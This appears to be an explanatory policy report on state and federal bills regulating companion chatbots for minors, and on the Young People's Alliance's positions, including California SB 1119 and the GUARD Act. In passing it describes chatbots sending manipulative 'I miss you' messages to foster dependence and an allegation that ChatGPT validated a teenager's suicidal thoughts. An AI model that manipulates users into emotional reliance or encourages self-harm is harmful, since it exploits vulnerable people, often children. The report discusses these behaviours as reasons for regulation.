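AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, differed from SB 243 by regulating which chatbots a company could offer to minors at all. The April 2025 version would have created a standards board to sort AI products for children by risk. The prohibited category included human-like companions likely to cause a child to form "an ongoing emotional attachment". The version that reached Newsom instead barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or violence or engaging in sexually explicit interactions.

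Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared that it might become "a total ban" on companion chatbots for minors. Rainey, who called the bill "crucial", attributed the veto to Newsom's allegiance to large technology companies. Newsom's stated reason has some merit. Developers can make harmful replies rare, but they cannot easily show that a language model is incapable of producing one, so the safest way to comply would have been to exclude minors. The group may have seen that as an advantage, but Newsom wanted young people to keep some access.

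### "I miss you"

The July 2025 Assembly analysis gave "I miss you" as an example of the messages chatbots send to "guilt" inactive users into coming back.

S 624 would not have made the message itself illegal. But it would have required the company to have a system to prevent emotional dependence, and to put the teenager's well-being ahead of its interest in winning back a user. The company would have struggled to defend a design that sent such messages to a lonely user who was already attached. When the teenager next opened the app, it would also have had to show a notice that the bot has no feelings, which contradicts the message. The same rules would have applied if the user were an adult.

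The early text of SB 243 applied most directly. It would have required the company to take reasonable steps to stop the bot from sending the message, because the message is an emotional reward that comes at an unpredictable time and encourages more use. This requirement would have protected adults too.

SB 243 as enacted permits the message. If the company knows the user is 15, it must disclose that the bot is AI and suggest a break after three hours of continuing conversation. The break requirement does not apply to a teenager who has stopped replying, because the conversation is no longer continuing. If the company does not know the user's age, it does not have to suggest a break, and it must disclose that the bot is AI only if a reasonable person would take it for a human.

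The final version of AB 1064 would have required the company to assess the bot as a whole. The committee's summary does not list "I miss you" as a harm, so the message would probably have been legal if the company could rule out the harms that are listed. But if the same bot could foreseeably encourage self-harm, the company could not have offered it to a 15-year-old, who would then never have received the message.

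### SB 1119, or Adam's Law

Newsom had promised in his veto message to work on another bill in 2026. Common Sense Media and OpenAI first proposed a ballot measure together, but put it on hold after child-safety and civil society groups criticised its contents and the attempt to bypass the legislature. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks then built on the measure in SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. The Assembly passed the bill on 31 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), and Newsom signed it on 10 September, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

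The law restores much of what SB 243 had lost. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, lists independent audits, risk assessments before a chatbot's release, and default limits on notifications, time and memory that only a parent can change. Operators must rely on an age signal from the user's device, which makes it harder for them to claim they didn't know a user's age. They are also liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulative messages that foster reliance and isolate a child from friends and family. A company would therefore have to try to stop the "I miss you" message, at least if it was part of such a pattern.

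This is the closest any of these enacted laws comes to S 624's duty on emotional dependence, though it protects only minors and names particular behaviour instead of relying on a general duty. OpenAI supported it. TechNet had complained in July that nobody could yet tell whether SB 243 was working, which was true partly because the 2025 amendments had postponed the first reports to July 2027.

The group is again missing from the July 2026 list of supporters, which includes Encode, its partner in the Replika complaint. It may still have lobbied informally, but no published source credits it with a role in SB 1119.

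### Virginia's "advocacy win"

The Young People's Alliance advertises "real wins through advocacy in Virginia" on its link page without naming a bill. The page also links to a column on chatbots and children that the group placed in the Richmond Times-Dispatch. The claim of wins could refer to any of three chatbot bills from the 2026 session, but none became law.

The Virginia bill whose wording most resembles the group's own was a House bill that, according to VPAP's summary (2026), would have required age verification and barred companies from making chatbots with "human-like features" available to minors. The group's coalition is named after the same idea. The bill died in committee on 18 February (BillTrack50, 2026). Another House bill, HB 635 by Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, included rules on self-harm and data privacy. On 9 February, the committee postponed it to 2027 (PolicyRisk,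 2026).

The third bill, Virginia's SB 796 by the Republican senator Tara Durant, got furthest. As introduced, it would have made operators verify that users were at least 18 before letting them use a companion chatbot, according to VPAP's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Chatbots and Minors Act* (2026). The Senate passed it on 17 February with 36 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Chatbots and Minors Act* (2026). Two weeks later a House committee postponed it to the next session (Virginia House of Delegates, *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda*, 2026). Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026) attributes the delay to the state's AI bills to an executive order by President Trump.

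The Senate vote on SB 796 is the most likely chatbot "win", but the group may have meant something else, such as its work on social media. In Tech Policy Press' *Virginia eyes AI chatbot rules as observable risks warrant action*, Kira Allmann explained that Virginia's technology commission was studying a House bill and a Senate bill because they had failed, and wanted to explore options in case their sponsors tried again.

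### Other states

The group's support is clearly documented for only two state chatbot bills, North Carolina's S 624 and California's AB 1064, and Rainey's article praising AB 1064 appeared after the veto. The group had no visible role in other states' efforts. In 2025, New York legislators proposed requiring parental consent for companion chatbots, and Minnesota legislators proposed barring minors from recreational chatbots. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists two laws that Tennessee enacted in 2026, one of which bans training a chatbot to be manipulative, and failed bills in South Carolina, South Dakota and Utah. Counting SB 1119, at least three of nearly 100 state chatbot bills became law in 2026, and the group has no documented role in any of the three.

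## What would the federal GUARD Act do, and what did the group want changed?

The GUARD Act would bar companies from letting anyone under 18 use an AI companion and require them to check the age of everyone who wants to use one. The Young People's Alliance welcomed the bill in October 2025 but asked its sponsors to concentrate on harmful design features. Six months later, senators had not met that request, but the group's executive director praised the bill without repeating it. A Senate committee approved the bill unanimously, but neither chamber appears to have voted on it by December 2026.

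### The bill as introduced

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act with four colleagues on 28 October 2025. The original text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025), defines a chatbot as any service that accepts open-ended input and generates replies its developer did not fully determine in advance. It exempts only tools that give limited replies and cannot discuss anything outside a narrow purpose. It defines an AI companion as a chatbot that responds in an adaptive, human-like way and "is designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy.

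The GUARD Act would have required companies to verify the age of every chatbot user, including people who never used companion chatbots. On the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have had to freeze all existing accounts until the users proved their age. Users could have done so with a government identity document or another reliable method, but not by just entering a birth date. Minors could have kept using ordinary chatbots but not companions.

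The GUARD Act would have required every chatbot to disclose at the start of each conversation, and again every 30 minutes, that it was not human. It would also have barred chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals, a rule that the "therapist" characters on Character.AI would have broken.

The bill would also create two federal crimes, both punishable only by fines. One would cover companies that knew, or recklessly ignored, that their chatbot might draw minors into sexually explicit conduct. The other would apply the same standard to chatbots that encouraged suicide, self-harm or imminent violence. The US attorney general would enforce the rest of the act through civil penalties. State attorneys general could only ask a court to stop a violation, and the bill would give injured users no right to sue.

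### What changed in committee

The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the bill's whole text in spring 2026. The table compares the original with the committee's version (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, 2026).

| Subject | October 2025 | Committee version |
|---|---|---|
| AI companion | Designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | Simulates a lasting relationship or emotional interaction, and also shows attachment, responds to emotional disclosures or presents itself as a lasting character or social being |
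| Age checks | Users of any chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| Proof of age | Government identity document or another reliable method | Also bank, device or app store accounts linked to verified identification |
| Notice that the bot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Crime concerning sexual content | Chatbot poses a risk of drawing minors into sexual conduct | Chatbot engages minors in sexual conduct or shows them such material |
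| Crime concerning suicide and violence | Encouraging, promoting or coercing, whatever the user's age | Soliciting, inducing or coercing minors |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $100,000 | $250,000 |

The new definition depends on how a chatbot behaves, so a company could not avoid the ban by calling its product an assistant. But this makes general-purpose chatbots hard to classify. ChatGPT might count as a companion when a teenager confides in it but not when they ask for help with algebra. OpenAI would then have to verify ages or stop ChatGPT from responding emotionally to anyone who had not proved they were an adult.

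The committee raised the fines but made the crimes harder to prove. A chatbot that validated a teenager's suicidal thoughts, as Adam Raine's parents allege ChatGPT did, arguably encouraged him, but a prosecutor would find it harder to show that it solicited or induced his death. The committee also removed the suicide provision's protection for adults.

### The joint statement

Eight organisations published a joint statement on the day Hawley introduced the bill, and the Young People's Alliance was the first signatory. In Fairplay's *Statement on the GUARD Act* (2025), they called the bill encouraging and thanked the two senators, but proposed three changes:

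- a stronger definition of AI companions, to protect users from the "wide array" of chatbots already causing harm;
- a focus on platform design, with a ban on features that maximise engagement at the expense of young people's safety;
- age-verification rules aimed more closely at keeping dangerous features away from minors.

The news article *Senators move to keep Big Tech’s creepy companion bots away from kids* reported that the Alliance and other child-safety groups "cheered" the announcement. They did support the bill, but the article did not mention that they thought a different kind of rule would work better. It also quoted a critic of the ban who preferred "curbs on manipulative design", which is close to what the signatories wanted.

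The committee partly met the request on age verification by limiting the checks to AI companions. It also rewrote the definition, but mainly to narrow it, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warned that the original could cover search summaries and research tools. It added no rule against features that maximise engagement.

Hiner nevertheless said in April 2026 that the bill had "strong protections" against companions "designed to addict and isolate us". Rep. Valerie Foushee's office published his comment with the House version. He may have thought a ban with a real chance of passing was worth supporting as it stood.

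### The coalition's recommendations

The group had already endorsed an adults-only rule in November 2025, as part of a coalition that included Common Sense Media, the conservative group American Compass and The Anxious Generation, an organisation led by the author Jonathan Haidt. Under the coalition's recommendations, which Axios obtained, only adults could use chatbots that build relationships with users or otherwise behave like humans, and platforms would have to use "reasonable" age verification.

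The coalition also wanted a private right of action and enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. The GUARD Act gives neither users nor the commission the power to enforce it, so bereaved families would still have to sue under older laws, as the parents of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine did.

The coalition was open to exempting therapeutic chatbots if regulators treated them like medical devices or a doctor supervised their use. Neither version of the GUARD Act has such an exemption. A therapeutic chatbot would almost certainly respond to emotional disclosures, so the committee's definition would probably cover it. Its maker could argue that a chatbot available only on prescription is not "publicly available", but the bill does not settle the point.

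The group's link page advertises its own "Human-Like AI Framework". The coalition considers a chatbot's features human-like if its behaviour could make people think it has a mind or feelings. The *Model State Law* from Public Citizen, another coalition member, puts a similar idea into legal language. It covers chatbots that claim to have feelings, simulate a relationship or nudge users to return for company, which would include California's "I miss you" example.

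### Restricting features and restricting access

A ban on access can have much the same effect as a ban on features. The committee's definition describes behaviour, so a company could comply by giving minors a version of its chatbot that doesn't express affection, play a lasting character or simulate a relationship.

But the two approaches differ when a teenager gets past the age check. The GUARD Act requires a company to block a user only if its verification process finds they are a minor. A 15-year-old who got through with a parent's credit card would get the full adult product, and apart from the two crimes, little in the bill would restrict how that product kept him talking. A rule on features that covered all users would still protect him.

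The other difficulty is that adults are also at risk if simulated affection creates dependence. The GUARD Act would let companies keep selling them the same design, while North Carolina's S 624 covered users of every age, for this or a similar reason.

The Young People's Alliance has also endorsed a model law without an access ban, the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), which would cover all chatbots and all users. Companies would have to remind users every hour that they were talking to a chatbot and assess their chatbots' risks every month. They would be liable for injuries their chatbots caused even if they had taken all reasonable care, and users could sue over breaches of the privacy and disclosure rules.

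The model law also limits the use of personal data from outside the conversation to shape a chatbot's replies. This resembles the group's 2023 social media bill, but the chatbot could still use what the user had typed, so the companion would not lose its memory.

A group can reasonably support both the GUARD Act and the model law, since either would restrict an industry it considers dangerous. But the two conflict when a parent wants a 16-year-old to have a companion chatbot. The model law would require parental consent to process the chats of children under 13 or under 18, depending on which age the state chose. The GUARD Act would bar the 16-year-old from using a companion chatbot even if the parent agreed.

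### The objections and the replies

On privacy, EFF argues that even the amended bill ties access to a person's real-world identity. Millions of Americans lack current government ID or an account at a major bank, and others may give up a service rather than hand over personal documents. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) adds that young people can easily get around many age checks.

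The bill's sponsors tried to address the privacy objection in the bill's text. Companies could collect only the minimum data needed, would have to encrypt it in transit and could not sell or share it. They could still keep the data for as long as they reasonably needed to "maintain compliance with this Act", which is a loose limit. The bill requires only periodic age checks, although The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that users would have to prove their age every time they talked to a companion.

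ITIF thinks the ban is unlikely to survive in court because it restricts a wide range of speech based on its content. R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* also opposes the ban on constitutional grounds. The bill addresses this challenge by declaring that protecting children from AI companions is "a compelling governmental interest", which is part of what the government must show under strict scrutiny.

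A declaration by Congress would not settle whether the bill's limits on speech are constitutional. The Alliance for a Better Future, which supports the House version, said the bill would "preserve constitutional freedoms" but did not explain how. The narrower definition is a better defence of the bill, since the government must also show that it has not restricted more speech than necessary. The committee also added a clause that would preserve the rest of the act if a court struck down one part.

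Critics also say minors would lose some benefits of AI companions. ITIF argues that most young people use companions as tools, for example to practise social skills, and that a ban would treat 13-year-olds and 16-year-olds alike despite their difference in maturity. EFF gives the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child.

In response, Foushee's office cites a June 2025 advisory from the American Psychological Association, according to which adolescents are less likely than adults to question a bot's accuracy and intent, and may struggle to tell simulated empathy from human understanding. This is a reason to doubt a teenager's judgement, but not a parent's. Some supporters have also exaggerated the problem. Senator Chris Murphy said nearly 70% of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship" (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley,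 *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). In Common Sense Media's survey, roughly that share had tried a companion at least once, for any purpose.

The last objection is that companies would exclude minors from more products than the law requires. EFF expects small developers in particular to block young users entirely rather than risk $250,000 per violation. It also worries that the definition could cover a customer service bot that responds kindly to a frustrated customer. That example is weak, because the bot would also have to simulate a relationship or an emotional interaction, and many such bots qualify for the narrow-purpose exemption. The risk is more serious for general-purpose chatbots.

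Hawley replies that the bill does not ban children from chatbots. But when Foushee introduced the House version, she weakened that reply by saying that minors "should not be able to interact with AI chatbots", which goes well beyond what the bill requires.

### The bill's progress in Congress

The committee approved the bill on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office. The vote was 22–0, Medill reported, and parents whose children had died or harmed themselves were in the room. The committee sent its version to the full Senate on 11 May, by which time Hawley had 19 cosponsors. In late June the bill was still waiting for a floor vote, and it does not appear to have received one since. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce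 it.

Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced the House version on the day of the committee vote. Duball, in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*, reported that Foushee wanted to keep the bill from stalling as the Kids Online Safety Act and a children's privacy bill had. The Senate had approved both, but they stalled in the House after amendments there threatened their bipartisan support.

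The two chambers have since disagreed again over children's online safety. In June 2026, the House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117, without the duty of care that senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Several senators called the package "toothless", and a Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, including measures on chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Unanimous support in one Senate committee is therefore weak evidence that the GUARD Act would pass the House.

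### Rival bills

Other senators have proposed regulating chatbots for minors without the GUARD Act's ban. Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require parental safeguards and stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). John Curtis and Adam Schiff's SAFE KIDS Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), also emphasises parents' role and addresses emotional dependence. Both bills are closer to the design focus that the Young People's Alliance requested in October 2025 than the GUARD Act is.

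The *Youth AI Privacy Act*, from the Office of Sen. Edward Markey, proposes new requirements for AI companies and cites "extreme emotional attachment" among the risks. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects on EFF's behalf to the CHATBOT Act's single set of rules for all parents. The Young People's Alliance does not appear to have taken a public position on any of these four bills.

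### State laws and the moratorium

Both versions of the GUARD Act would leave in force any state law that is "at least as protective" of chatbot users. ITIF criticizes this because companies would still face different rules in different states. It is an advantage for the Young People's Alliance, which was campaigning in several states. The October 2025 statement urged states to keep acting while Congress deliberated.

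Even with the clause, a company could argue that California's SB 1119 is less protective than a ban because it lets minors use companion chatbots under strict design rules. A court might reply that the company can obey both laws by keeping minors away from companion chatbots and applying California's rules to its other chatbots.

The same strategy explains why the group opposes a federal moratorium on state AI laws. A broad moratorium could block bills like S 624 before Congress had passed anything to replace them. Members of Congress have tried to attach sweeping limits on state AI laws to the budget and the annual defence bill, but those attempts failed, according to EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to develop a national policy framework for AI.

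In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators on a later Senate draft wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also to override state AI laws. A federal duty of care could help the group's cause if it covered emotional harm, but the group could lose state laws such as SB 1119.
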